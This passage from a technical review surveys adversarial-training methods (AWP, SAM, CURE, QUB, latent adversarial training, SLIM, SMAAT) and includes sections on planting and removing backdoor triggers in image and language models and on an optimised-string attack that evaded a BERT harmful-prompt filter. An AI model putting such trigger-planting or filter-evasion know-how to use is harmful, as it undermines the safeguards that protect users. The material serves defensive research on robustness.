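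AWP depends on its inner attack as much as PGD training does. The attack supplies the training images and determines which weight direction counts as sensitive. AWP's gains appeared with both L∞ and L2 training, but they were measured only against attacks of the type and size used in training, so they aren't evidence of robustness to other types.

Gradient masking is unlikely to explain these gains. A network with masked gradients should do worse against an attack that doesn't use gradients than against one that does. The AWP network kept 62.65% accuracy under SPSA, which estimates the direction of attack from the network's outputs alone, and 58.14% under PGD. The TRADES gain was also about as large under AutoAttack (3.09 points) as under PGD (2.94).

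### A flat weight landscape and a small gap

The case for AWP came from a study of the robust generalisation gap, the difference between robust accuracy on the training images and on new ones. The researchers moved a trained network's weights along a random direction and plotted the adversarial loss at each point. They scaled the direction to match the size of each filter, again because absolute weight sizes mean little.

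At every point on the curve, they used PGD to generate new adversarial examples for the network with the moved weights. Earlier studies had reused adversarial examples built for the original network and found no clear connection. Those examples work less well on a changed network, so they understate the loss.

The new plots made the connection easy to see. In a 200-epoch run, the gap stayed small and the landscape flat until test robustness peaked at epoch 103, after which the gap grew and the landscape sharpened. The same happened with other network designs, data sets and learning-rate schedules, and with L2 attacks. TRADES, early stopping and two other improvements on PGD training all produced flatter landscapes than plain PGD training, and methods with flatter landscapes had smaller gaps.

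But a small gap doesn't guarantee high robustness. Early stopping gave the flattest landscape of these methods and the smallest gap, but not the best test accuracy, because it stopped when robust accuracy on the training images was only about 60%. AWP's landscape was flattest at γ = 0.02, but that much weight perturbation lowered robust accuracy on both training and test images. These plots can't show whether flatness causes any of the gain.

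The direction of the weight perturbation matters a lot. Random perturbations had to be about 200 times as large as AWP's to flatten the loss landscape to a similar degree, and at that size they damaged training. In the two-weight example, half of all directions are fairly steep, but a network with millions of weights may have only a few steep directions, and a random perturbation will mostly miss them.

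Later work has put more of the weight perturbation where the loss is steepest. In *The Geometry of Robustness*, Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) fine-tune CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Their method, GRACE, estimates the curvature of each layer and lets the perturbation vary in more directions in layers with higher curvature. On ImageNet, GRACE reached 22.4% accuracy under PGD at 4/255, while a fine-tuning method designed to preserve CLIP's general abilities had 0%. But GRACE also trains on adversarial images and aligns their internal features with those of clean ones, so the improvement can't be credited to the weight perturbation alone.

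### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Leaving out the attack on the images turns AWP into something very close to sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method for improving accuracy on clean data:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + v, x, y) ]

SAM takes one gradient step of length ρ to weights with higher loss, computes the training gradient there and applies it to the original weights. It uses only clean images, so it is attack-agnostic in the strict sense. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Wei, Zhu and Zhang, 2023) found that it still makes networks somewhat more robust. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) tries to explain why.

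When a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, perturbing the input by δ gives W(x + δ) = Wx + Wδ, and perturbing the weights by V gives (W + V)x = Wx + Vx. If the later layers learn to tolerate the added term Vx, they may also tolerate Wδ.

For a single linear classifier and a single input, the effects of weight and input perturbations can match exactly. An L2 change of size ε to the input lowers the score by at most ε‖θ‖, and an L2 change of size ρ to the weights lowers it by at most ρ‖x‖. If the weight limit is relative, as in AWP, then ρ = γ‖θ‖ and the largest drop is γ‖θ‖‖x‖, the same as for an input perturbation of size γ‖x‖. For the earlier classifier, with weights (2, −1) and input (0.3, 0.2), the label flips at γ = 0.50, which corresponds to the L2 margin of 0.179.

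SAM usually limits the weight perturbation to a fixed size ρ, so robustness to weight perturbations no longer matches robustness to input perturbations. Doubling the weights to (4, −2) doubles the weight perturbation needed to flip the label, from 1.11 to 2.22, but leaves the decision boundary and the input margin of 0.179 unchanged. Larger weights can therefore account for part of a network's robustness to SAM's perturbations. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, discourages this but doesn't rule it out. SAM also normally uses one weight perturbation v for a whole batch, whereas an attacker can choose a different input perturbation δ for every image.

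### The duality in a model with reliable and weak inputs

Zhang, He and colleagues also analyse a linear classifier that can weight either a reliable input or many fragile ones more heavily. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input x₁ equals y with probability p and −y otherwise, and no small perturbation can change its sign. Each of the other n inputs follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. These inputs are useful together, but because η is small, an attacker can easily shift them all towards the wrong label.

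The classifier predicts the sign of w·x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ₊₁. By symmetry the fragile inputs can all have weight 1, so w measures how much the classifier relies on the robust input. If y is +1, the sum S of the fragile inputs has mean ηn and variance n, and

accuracy(w) = p · Pr(S > −w) + (1 − p) · Pr(S > w)

At the best w the derivative is zero, which requires

p · exp(−(w + ηn)²/2n) = (1 − p) · exp(−(w − ηn)²/2n)

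Taking logarithms of both sides leaves ln(p/(1 − p)) = 2ηw, so ordinary training gives w* = ln(p/(1 − p)) / 2η.

The best attack lowers every fragile input by ε, which replaces η with η − ε. Adversarial training therefore gives a larger w than ordinary training does, w = ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2(η − ε)). With p = 0.9 and η = 0.1, w is about 11 under ordinary training and about 22 under adversarial training with ε = 0.05.

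For SAM, the proof perturbs only w, by up to ρ in either direction. Accuracy has a single peak at w*, so it is always lowest at one end of the interval from w − ρ to w + ρ, and SAM's best w makes accuracy equal at both ends. Accuracy falls more slowly above w* than below it, so this w is greater than w*. SAM therefore also relies more on the robust input than ordinary training does.

Zhang, He and colleagues estimate that SAM multiplies w* by about 1 + 2ρ²/3, but their proof replaces a factor of exp(−w²/2n) with exp(−w²). With the original factor, the same calculation gives 1 + ρ²/3n. For n = 100 and ρ = 1, w rises from 10.99 to 11.02. The linear model supports the claim that SAM changes w in the same direction as adversarial training, but it changes w very little, and something else probably explains most of SAM's effect on real networks.

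### How much robustness SAM gives

These results are for a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack had an L2 budget of 32/255, a quarter of the usual one.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (SGD) | 94.5% | 31.7% | 35.2% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7% | 51.8% | 54.9% |
| PGD, L∞ | 84.5% | 79.5% | 82.0% |
| PGD, L2 | 89.2% | 84.8% | 80.4% |

SAM added 20 points of robust accuracy without lowering clean accuracy. That was well under half the gain from adversarial training, and the perturbations were so small that the ordinary network still classified a third of the perturbed images correctly. The image-classification tests don't include SAM at the usual perturbation size of 8/255. The paper also reports 47.8% accuracy under AutoAttack for the ρ = 0.3 network in one comparison and 57.8% in another, so the gains vary more than the table suggests.

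On CIFAR-100, Zhang, He and colleagues highlight a rise in robust accuracy from 3.4% to 25.4% with SAM. The lower figure comes from a network trained with Adam, a popular optimiser that did badly in these tests. Ordinary SGD training reached 11.4%. Adversarial training with a perturbation budget of only 1/255 reached 58.6%, but lowered clean accuracy by 4.4 points. Someone who cares only about very small perturbations might well prefer adversarial training to SAM.

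SAM can more fairly be called attack-agnostic, because it isn't fitted to any type of attack. It helped against StAdv, which distorts images, about as much as against L2 attacks. Against Pixle, which rearranges pixels, it raised accuracy only from 10.0% to 14.3%. With ρ = 0.3, it reduced accuracy on images with ordinary corruptions such as fog and noise from 34.91% to 32.60%.

The advantage is clearer in a test on film reviews. Zhang, He and colleagues used two word-replacement attacks, PSO and IGA, on a small language model that classifies reviews as positive or negative.

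| Training | Attack success rate, PSO | Attack success rate, IGA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.7% | 84.1% |
| SAM | 17.1% | 74.5% |
| On PSO examples | 16.9% | 86.8% |
| On IGA examples | 22.1% | 71.7% |

Training on one attack's examples did little or nothing against the other attack. SAM worked nearly as well against each attack as training on that attack's own examples, though 74.5% is still a very high attack success rate.

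The growing weights could make SAM look more robust than it is. Larger weights give larger logits, and once the correct class has a probability very close to 1, the loss gradient almost vanishes and PGD has little gradient to follow. AutoAttack guards against this because one of its attacks uses a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. SAM's lead over ordinary training was 17 points under L2 PGD and 20 under AutoAttack, so vanishing gradients don't seem to explain it.

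Worst-case weight perturbation isn't always better than random perturbation, either. In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) tried to train networks that keep working when noisy hardware corrupts their weights. SAM beat training on random weight noise when the corruption was small but did poorly when it was large.

### Penalising curvature in the input

Loss can also rise steeply as the input changes. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) found that a few epochs of adversarial fine-tuning greatly reduced the curvature of the loss with respect to the input.

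Curvature matters because it brings the decision boundary closer. Suppose the loss must rise by c before the label changes, its slope at the image is g, and its largest curvature is ν. If the steepest direction is also the most curved, the distance to the boundary is

(g/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1)

If c and g are both 1, this distance is close to 1 when there is almost no curvature, 0.5 when ν is 4, and 0.2 when ν is 40. The formula assumes that the loss is roughly quadratic near the image. The two directions don't coincide exactly in real networks, but they were fairly close after adversarial fine-tuning, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90.

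This is compatible with the explanation from Goodfellow and colleagues, who attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear. A linear function can be steep, and 3,072 small changes add up whether or not the loss also curves, though curvature makes a steep slope worse.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then tried to reduce curvature directly. Their method, CURE, adds this penalty to the ordinary loss on clean images:

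‖∇ₓL(x + hz) − ∇ₓL(x)‖²

Here z is the direction of an FGSM step, rescaled to length 1, and h is a small distance. The penalty is zero if the gradient is the same at both points, as it is when the loss is linear between them. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning with CURE, a ResNet-18 that had started with no robustness had 36.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 43.7% for PGD training. A WideResNet reached 41.4% with CURE and 45.8% with PGD training. Flattening the input landscape therefore recovers most of the benefit of adversarial training.

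CURE borrows FGSM's direction, which suits L∞ attacks, but it has no full inner attack because it never searches for the worst perturbation or trains on the loss there. Its penalty takes less computation than ten PGD steps, but *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) found that training with explicit curvature penalties was about four times slower than standard training. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) uses a penalty that needs no input gradients. With fixed settings, this penalty improved robustness but lowered test accuracy by 1–2%.

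Gradient masking is a more serious worry for CURE than for AWP. CURE penalizes the difference between gradients at two nearby points, so the penalty is zero if both gradients are zero. A network could avoid the penalty with a loss that is flat around each image and jumps at a distance between h and ε. PGD would start on the flat part and have no gradient to follow. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warned about small gradients and checked for masking. Accuracy barely changed with 100 PGD steps instead of 20 (41.1%), and the gradient-free SPSA attack did no better than PGD (44.5%). This evidence against masking is good, but not as strong as for AWP, because AutoAttack didn't exist yet.

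*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) calculates an upper limit on a whole network's curvature from its layers and penalizes that limit during training. The limit also gives a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation within a calculated radius of each image can change its label, regardless of the gradients.

Less curvature isn't better everywhere in a network. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied how sharply the activation function bends while using three existing adversarial training methods. Accuracy under AutoAttack was highest when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, and fell on both sides of that range. An activation that bends too little leaves the network close to linear and limits what it can learn. The weight loss landscape was also flattest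 in the same range, so smoothing one part of the network too far made the landscape as a whole sharper. (They trained each setting only once, but the pattern held across two network designs and two data sets.)

### The Quadratic Upper Bound loss

CURE replaces the inner attack with a penalty, whereas *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) keeps the attack and changes the loss that the weight update minimises. The change is meant to improve fast adversarial training, which relies on single-step attacks.

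Let f be the logits on the clean image, d the change in the logits under attack, and p the vector of class probabilities on the clean image. Let y be the vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is p − y, so Taylor's theorem gives

L(f + d) = L(f) + d · (p − y) + ½ dᵀHd

where H is the matrix of second derivatives at some point between f and f + d. If the class probabilities there are q, the diagonal entries of H are qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) and the others are −qᵢqⱼ. The absolute values in row i add up to 2qᵢ(1 − qᵢ), which is never more than ½. No eigenvalue of H can exceed the largest of these row sums, so dᵀHd is at most ½‖d‖². The result is the Quadratic Upper Bound (QUB) loss:

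QUB = L(f) + d · (p − y) + ¼‖d‖²

Suppose a two-class model has logits (2, 0) on a clean image of the first class, and an attack moves them to (1, 1). The clean loss is 0.13 and the loss under attack is 0.69. QUB is 0.13 + 0.24 + 0.50 = 0.87, a little above the loss under attack. If the attack had moved the logits to (−8, 10), the loss under attack would be 18 and QUB would be about 52. The bound therefore goes from fairly tight to very loose as the change in the logits grows.

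QUB's last term penalises any movement of the logits, even one that lowers the loss. ALR and ISEAT also penalise the distance between clean and attacked logits. QUB's weight of ¼ comes from its derivation, so it doesn't need tuning as theirs do.

You and Lee tried using QUB throughout training and also tried shifting gradually from QUB back to the ordinary adversarial loss. The gradual shift usually kept more clean accuracy but gained less robustness. The results below are for QUB used throughout training, with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The four methods listed below PGD all use single-step attacks.

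| Training | Clean | Clean with QUB | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with QUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ten steps | 81.53% | 80.24% | 48.33% | 49.91% |
| N-FGSM (adds noise first) | 81.21% | 80.76% | 45.17% | 47.00% |
| FGSM-CKPT (varies the step size) | 90.02% | 87.63% | 37.22% | 41.53% |
| FGSM-UAP (starts from shared perturbations) | 81.62% | 79.70% | 47.75% | 47.76% |
| FGSM-RS (random start) | 84.32% | 71.13% | 43.34% | 38.48% |

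The gains are mostly modest. In the same experiments, TRADES did better than PGD with QUB, reaching 82.11% clean accuracy and 50.16% under AutoAttack, though it took about a third longer to train. Results also varied between runs. In a separate comparison at the same budget, N-FGSM without QUB reached 48.98%, nearly four points more than in the table. That difference is twice the gain attributed to QUB there.

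You and Lee also trained and tested networks at four budgets. QUB's advantage over PGD training shrank from 2.06 points at 4/255 to 0.70 at 16/255, as expected, since its bound loosens as the logits move further.

QUB bounds the loss only at the perturbation that the inner attack finds. If a single-step attack misses the worst point in the ball, the loss there can be far above the bound. This seems to happen with FGSM-RS. You and Lee suggest that it often produces misleading adversarial examples, and that QUB then smooths the loss around the wrong points.

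Three results support the claim that QUB flattens the input loss landscape. A plot around one image shows a much smoother surface when FGSM-CKPT uses QUB. Over 1,000 test images, the largest curvature of the loss was generally lower with QUB. Adversarial sparsity, which estimates how far away the nearest successful perturbations are, was higher with QUB at every budget from 4/255 to 16/255.

The curvature measurement is the weakest evidence of robustness among these. It describes the loss at the clean image, where a very confident network can have almost no curvature even if the loss rises steeply a short distance away. The same flatness can make PGD overestimate robustness. The results for FGSM-UAP show why AutoAttack, the stronger test, matters. Adding QUB raised its accuracy by 0.92 points under 20-step PGD but by only 0.01 under AutoAttack.

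## Finding and correcting weak hidden layers

AWP and SAM perturb a network's weights, which indirectly changes its hidden activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. In an image classifier, early activations tend to track edges and colours, and later ones track parts of objects. Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the activations directly. It searches for a small change to the activations at some layer that makes the model fail, then trains the network to give the right answer despite that change.

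### Why search inside the network

Suppose someone plants a trojan, or backdoor, in a classifier by tampering with its training data, so that it labels any picture with ten particular white pixels as "truck". The network might implement this with one neuron whose activation is max(0, s − 9), where s is the sum of the ten pixel values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. In an ordinary picture, s might be 5, so the activation is 0. An L∞ attacker with a budget of 8/255 can raise s by only about 0.31, which leaves the activation at 0. Because small changes to the pixels don't affect this neuron, the gradient that PGD follows doesn't reveal the flaw either.

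An attack on the hidden layer can raise the neuron's activation directly. If the score for "truck" grows with that activation, the gradient points toward raising it. Training on the altered activations then weakens the link between the neuron and the label "truck", even if no training picture contains the ten white pixels.

Jermyn (2022) made this argument in *Latent Adversarial Training* with a more extreme case, a model that misbehaves only when it sees the solution to a hard cryptographic problem. Finding an input that triggers the misbehaviour requires solving the problem, but finding the internal state that triggers it might be easy.

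The attack on the activations needs limits, or it will always succeed. If it can alter the last layer freely, it can produce the wrong answer directly, and training against that teaches the model nothing useful. Jermyn proposed keeping the attack away from the last few layers, limiting it to perhaps 10% of a layer's activations, and capping the size of each change.

A commenter on the post pointed out that capping the change to each activation could prevent the attack from turning on the switch neuron directly. If the neuron has to rise to 10 and the cap is 1, the attack has to work through many earlier neurons, which may be as hard as finding the triggering input. Limiting the overall change instead avoids this problem. For example, an L2 ball of radius 10 allows a change of 10 to one activation, or 0.1 to each of 10,000.

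Another commenter worried that training might hide the switch instead of removing it. The model would then resist the hidden attack only because the attack could no longer find the flaw, similar to gradient masking at the input.

### Fragile layers in robust networks

Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) introduced the name LAT in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, though they cite work from 2018 that had already perturbed hidden activations during training. They attacked PGD-trained networks at various depths and found that the layers after the point of attack were less robust on their own than the whole network. Robustness generally fell with depth, then recovered somewhat in the last few layers.

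Fragile hidden layers don't necessarily help an attacker who can only alter images. Suppose the first half of a network shrinks every perturbation tenfold and the second half magnifies it tenfold. The second half is very fragile, but the perturbation leaves the network the same size as it entered. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether fixing the second half makes the whole network more robust.

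Kumari and colleagues fine-tuned their PGD-trained networks on a weighted sum of two losses, one for PGD images and one for perturbed activations. The best setting on CIFAR-10 gave 80% of the weight to the loss on perturbed activations. They compared this method with further PGD training and with adding random noise to the activations. The accuracies below were measured under 100-step PGD.

| Data set | PGD fine-tuning | Hidden noise | LAT |
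|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.19% | 46.41% | 53.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.21% | 21.86% | 26.41% |
| SVHN | 53.52% | 53.96% | 59.97% |
| Restricted ImageNet (9 classes) | 16.04% | 17.32% | 20.11% |
| MNIST | 92.92% | 92.16% | 93.31% |

The CIFAR-10 gain took only two epochs. Clean accuracy changed by less than a percentage point on every data set except Restricted ImageNet, where it fell by about two. Random noise had almost no effect on most data sets, so the worst-case direction matters inside the network as it does at the input. The CIFAR-10 network also did better than the PGD baseline under the gradient-free SPSA attack, which makes gradient masking less likely, but AutoAttack didn't exist yet and so couldn't be used as a further check.

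The table uses the best layer for each data set, which probably overstates LAT's accuracy only slightly, at least on CIFAR-10. There, picking one of four layers at random at each step gave 53.50% accuracy under 10-step PGD, compared with 53.84% for the best layer.

This version of LAT still depends on the type of attack, because it trains on L∞ adversarial images and sets the size of the hidden-layer perturbation ball in proportion to how far those images shift the activations.

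### The LAT objective, step by step

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, left the altered inputs out. They split the network at a chosen layer into f, which turns an input into activations, and g, which turns the activations into an output. The objective is

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

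where θ contains the weights of both parts. The only difference from ordinary adversarial training is that δ now comes after f. One training step works as follows:

1. Run the clean input through f and keep the activations f(x).
2. Run PGD on δ, starting from f(x) instead of the pixels. This only requires passes through g, so it is cheaper when the chosen layer is deep.
3. Finish the forward pass from the worst activations found, with the original label y.
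4. Update the weights to lower that loss, holding δ fixed.

Casper and colleagues also clip the perturbed activations to the range of the unperturbed activations in the current batch, to keep the attack from moving to irrelevant states. They use one range for all neurons. A separate range for each neuron would prevent the attack from turning on the switch in the trojan example, because the switch stays at 0 on every clean picture.

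The attack can still produce activations that no real input would cause. Defending against these may waste some of the network's capacity, but it may also protect against failures that input attacks miss. Casper and colleagues use the hidden-layer attack as a stand-in for failures that nobody has thought of, rather than to defend against an attacker who can change the model's activations directly.

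### Choosing the layer and the size of the ball

A perturbation budget of 8/255 at the input means roughly the same thing for every model, but the effect of a hidden perturbation of a given size depends on how the layers are scaled. AWP uses a relative limit for the same reason. Suppose the activations are (1, 0.5) and the rest of the network computes the score 2a₁ − a₂, which is 1.5. An L2 perturbation of 0.5 can lower the score by 1.12. If the activations are doubled and the weights applied to them are halved, the score is still 1.5, but the same size of perturbation can lower it by only 0.56.

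Since LAT trains both parts of the network, it could in principle reduce its loss just by making the activations larger. Limiting the perturbation's size in proportion to the size of the activations prevents this, and Casper and colleagues did so when they compared layers. They also tried scaling each neuron's perturbation by how much its activation varies within a batch, which made no clear difference.

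They chose the layer by trying many and keeping one that gave good clean and robust performance. In the image network, this was the output of the last convolutional block, just before the final averaging. In the two language models, it was an early layer, the third of 24 in one and the fourth of 32 in the other.

More recent papers vary a lot in the layers and radius they use. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) perturbs a language model at the word embeddings and at layers 8, 16 and 24, within an L2 radius of 6. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses a radius of 2 at four layers, at about 20%, 45%, 70% and 90% of the model's depth. These radii can't be compared without knowing how large the activations are.

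### Tests on unfamiliar attacks and planted trojans

Casper and colleagues planted eight trojans in each model by fine-tuning it on tampered data. They then fine-tuned it on clean data using LAT, ordinary adversarial training or random perturbations to its hidden activations, and measured how well it resisted both the trojans and attacks that none of the methods had trained on.

The researchers ran each method several times with different budgets and tested saved copies of the model from each run. They drew each method's Pareto frontier, which consists of the copies that no other copy beats on both clean performance and robustness. A larger area under the frontier means a better set of trade-offs.

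The image model was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Four of its trojans had a 64 × 64 pixel patch as the trigger, and the other four had a natural feature that already appeared in some pictures. The unfamiliar attacks were 18 from an existing benchmark, excluding FGSM and PGD because they were too similar to the attacks used in adversarial training.

The second model, DeBERTa-v3-large, classified texts by whether they described someone being injured. Its trojans were eight mislabelled sentences, each repeated 250 times in the training data, and its unfamiliar attacks were texts people had written to fool such a classifier. The table shows how much more LAT improved the area under the frontier than adversarial training did.

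| Model | Test | LAT's extra improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 18 unfamiliar attacks | 68% |
| Images | Patch trojans | 68% |
| Images | Natural-feature trojans | 1.5% |
| Injury texts | Human-written attacks | 1.1% |
| Injury texts | Trojans | 1.0% |

These percentages are relative. If adversarial training had increased the area by 0.10, an improvement 68% greater would be 0.168.

The two large gains are impressive, and every point on the image frontiers came from LAT. However, adversarial training was a poor baseline for unfamiliar attacks. Training on norm-bounded perturbations left most of its checkpoints less robust to those attacks than the model had been before adversarial training.

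The text results are close to a tie, perhaps partly because the methods were so similar. Words are discrete, so gradients can't change them directly. "Adversarial training" here meant perturbing the word embeddings, the lists of numbers the model first converts words into. LAT made the same kind of change a few layers later. None of the methods trained on adversarial text, so the experiment can't show whether LAT would work better than training on such text.

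The last model, Llama-2-7b-chat, generates text. Casper and colleagues fine-tuned it on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, along with trojans that made it output a nonsensical sentence when it saw a keyword. They then fine-tuned it on desirable text only, with LAT at layer 4, and checked whether the loss rose on the undesirable text and the trojans, a sign that the model was forgetting them.

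The results depended on the data. On BeaverTails, a set of harmless and harmful answers, LAT made the model forget harmful text with less damage to its performance on harmless text than adversarial training did. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the losses on preferred and rejected answers moved together under every method, so that test couldn't distinguish the methods. For removing trojans, LAT worked better on the Anthropic data and adversarial training worked better on BeaverTails, although the eight trojans were the same.

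Under certain budgets and stopping times, further training with any of the three methods, including LAT, made the trojans stronger. It lowered the loss on the trojan sentences, even though the training data no longer contained them. Casper and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety training.

### How much LAT needs to know about the failure

Casper and colleagues describe LAT as a defence that needs no knowledge of the vulnerabilities and no inputs that trigger them. The inner attack fits this description because it uses only clean data and the ordinary loss, but the whole procedure fits less well, since they picked the layer partly by its robust performance.

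For the injury classifier, the published comparison of layers repeats the experiment with the human-written attacks. Those attacks weren't used in training, but they seem to have influenced the choice of layer 3. The strict standard described earlier also covers the choice of settings, so LAT doesn't meet it here.

Choosing the budget and stopping time raises a similar problem. A Pareto frontier shows the best available trade-offs, but finding it requires testing every saved copy of the model against the attack. A developer who doesn't know about a trojan can't do that and has to pick a copy some other way. Both methods had several budgets, so the comparison is fair to adversarial training in this respect, but only LAT also had a choice of layers. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that LAT is less predictable than adversarial training and sensitive to the choice of layer, and that its budget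 is hard to set in a principled way.

A developer could plant their own trojans, tune the layer and budget on those, and hope that the settings carry over to unknown ones. The BeaverTails result suggests they might not, because a different method worked better against the same eight trojans when the surrounding text changed.

Some later methods deliberately use more knowledge of the behaviour they are meant to prevent. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri et al.) aims the hidden perturbation at a particular bad behaviour. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) instead searches for varied perturbations without specifying a target response.

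### Diagnosing weak modules

LAT's sweep finds a good layer by trial and error. *Towards Robust Training via Gradient-diversified Backpropagation* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025) looked for weak parts of the network more directly. It computed the trace of the Hessian, which measures how sharply the loss curves as the weights change, for each module of an image classifier. Compared with ordinary training, PGD training lowered the trace in the early modules but raised it substantially in the deep ones.

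Their explanation is that ordinary attacks aim only at the final loss and so disturb the deep layers most. On this view, the disturbance is so strong that these layers never train properly. The remedy, the Stochastic Loss Integration Method (SLIM), changes the inner attack. For each attack, SLIM picks a hidden layer l at random and maximises

L(f(x′), y) + λ · D(fₗ(x), fₗ(x′))

Here D compares the layer's activations on the clean and altered images, using one of three formulas chosen at random. The weight λ is a random number between −1 and 1. If D is the squared distance, a positive λ favours images that move the activations further, and a negative λ favours those that move them less. The attack still alters pixels, so SLIM isn't a form of LAT. SLIM also doesn't use the diagnosis, since it is as likely to pick a healthy layer as a weak one.

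These are accuracies on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. LAFEAT is an attack that alters the image but uses the network's hidden features to guide the search. MART is a variant of adversarial training that gives more weight to misclassified images.

| Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 84.07% | 46.63% | 38.07% | 38.68% |
| PGD with SLIM | 84.96% | 51.10% | 38.71% | 43.67% |
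| TRADES | 84.97% | 49.66% | 45.34% | 40.08% |
| TRADES with SLIM | 84.71% | 51.37% | 45.86% | 43.91% |
| MART | 81.51% | 55.04% | 41.76% | 41.12% |
| MART with SLIM | 82.25% | 55.31% | 42.05% | 44.46% |

SLIM adds three to five points under LAFEAT but only 0.3 to 0.6 under AutoAttack. An attacker would use whichever attack works better. Measured by each network's lower accuracy under the two attacks, SLIM's gain is 0.64 points for PGD training, 0.93 for MART and 3.83 for TRADES, and only the TRADES gain is substantial. LAFEAT brought the plain TRADES network's accuracy five points lower than AutoAttack did, so AutoAttack can miss weaknesses.

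The baselines are weak as well. Gao and colleagues' PGD-trained ResNet-18 had 48.57% accuracy under AutoAttack, ten points higher than the PGD-trained baseline here. He and colleagues trained without data augmentation, which usually makes overfitting worse, so SLIM's varied attacks may partly be compensating for the missing augmentation.

SLIM lowered the Hessian trace in the deep modules, as intended. For PGD training, this diagnostic fell by a large amount, but accuracy under AutoAttack rose by less than a point.

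### Intrinsic dimension and the type of network

Adversarial training makes image classifiers much more robust but lowers their clean accuracy. Encoder language models such as BERT, which turn a whole text into a representation for tasks like classification, gain less robustness but keep or even improve their clean accuracy. Decoders, which generate text one word at a time, become more robust when training perturbs several of their layers.

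*Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues, 2025) traces these differences to the shape of the data inside each network. It starts from the manifold conjecture that real data lie near a simple surface, which Chen and colleagues' run-time repair also assumes. Adversarial examples that leave the surface are unlike anything the model has had to handle, and training on them improves robustness. Those that stay on it resemble extra training data, and training on them improves clean accuracy.

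The intrinsic dimension of a layer is the smallest number of variables needed to describe its activations. To estimate it, the researchers divide each data point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest. This ratio, μ, tends to be close to 1 when the intrinsic dimension is high. If the intrinsic dimension is I, μ has the density I · μ^−(I+1), so the average of ln μ is 1/I. For example, an average of 0.05 would mean a dimension of about 20.

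The argument depends on the ratio of a layer's intrinsic dimension to its number of neurons. If a layer has 1,000 neurons and the surface is flat with 20 dimensions, a perturbation in a random direction would have, on average, only 2% of its squared length along the surface, and the rest would point away from it. Attacks aren't random, so the researchers also measured how far adversarial examples lay from the main directions in which the clean activations vary. The two measures mostly agreed.

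*Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, covers eight models. In three image classifiers and three decoders, the relative dimension was lowest in the early layers, so input attacks mostly left the surface. In the two encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, it was lowest in the late layers, so attacks on the input or the embeddings mostly stayed on the surface. This would explain why adversarial training improves robustness less in encoders and also lowers their clean accuracy less.

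The proposed method, SMAAT, perturbs the layer with the lowest relative dimension. For image classifiers and decoders, this is the first layer, which makes SMAAT the same as standard adversarial training. For BERT, it is the last layer. The results below are for BERT on news topics (AG News) and reviews (IMDB and Yelp). Each cell gives clean accuracy, followed by average accuracy under three word-replacement attacks. FreeLB++ is an earlier method that perturbs the first layer.

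| Training | AG News | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% / 34.2% | 92.2% / 8.7% | 97.0% / 8.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% / 47.1% | 93.2% / 32.6% | 95.6% / 10.6% |
| SMAAT | 94.6% / 73.5% | 92.2% / 67.4% | 97.0% / 75.9% |

When Altinisik and colleagues perturbed one BERT layer at a time on the Yelp data, robustness rose with depth and clean accuracy barely changed, as the account predicts. SMAAT also helped classifiers that screen harmful prompts. On one set of prompts, an attack that appends a string of optimised characters got every prompt past the ordinary BERT filter and none past the SMAAT version. On another set, the SMAAT filter caught only 51.6%, up from 26.4%. Training took about a third as long as standard adversarial training, because the inner attack passes through so little of the network. (The 2025 abstract gives a smaller saving, 25–33%.)

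These gains are surprisingly large for such a small change. SMAAT freezes every layer before the one it perturbs, so in BERT it retrains only the classifier at the end. An altered review therefore produces the same activations at the classifier's input as before, and any improvement has to come from the classifier. Its decision boundary may be better, but the gains could also come from another form of masking. Word-replacement attacks use the model's scores to choose words, and scores very close to 0 or 1 would provide little information for that choice. Testing SMAAT on texts that had already fooled the ordinary model would help distinguish these explanations.

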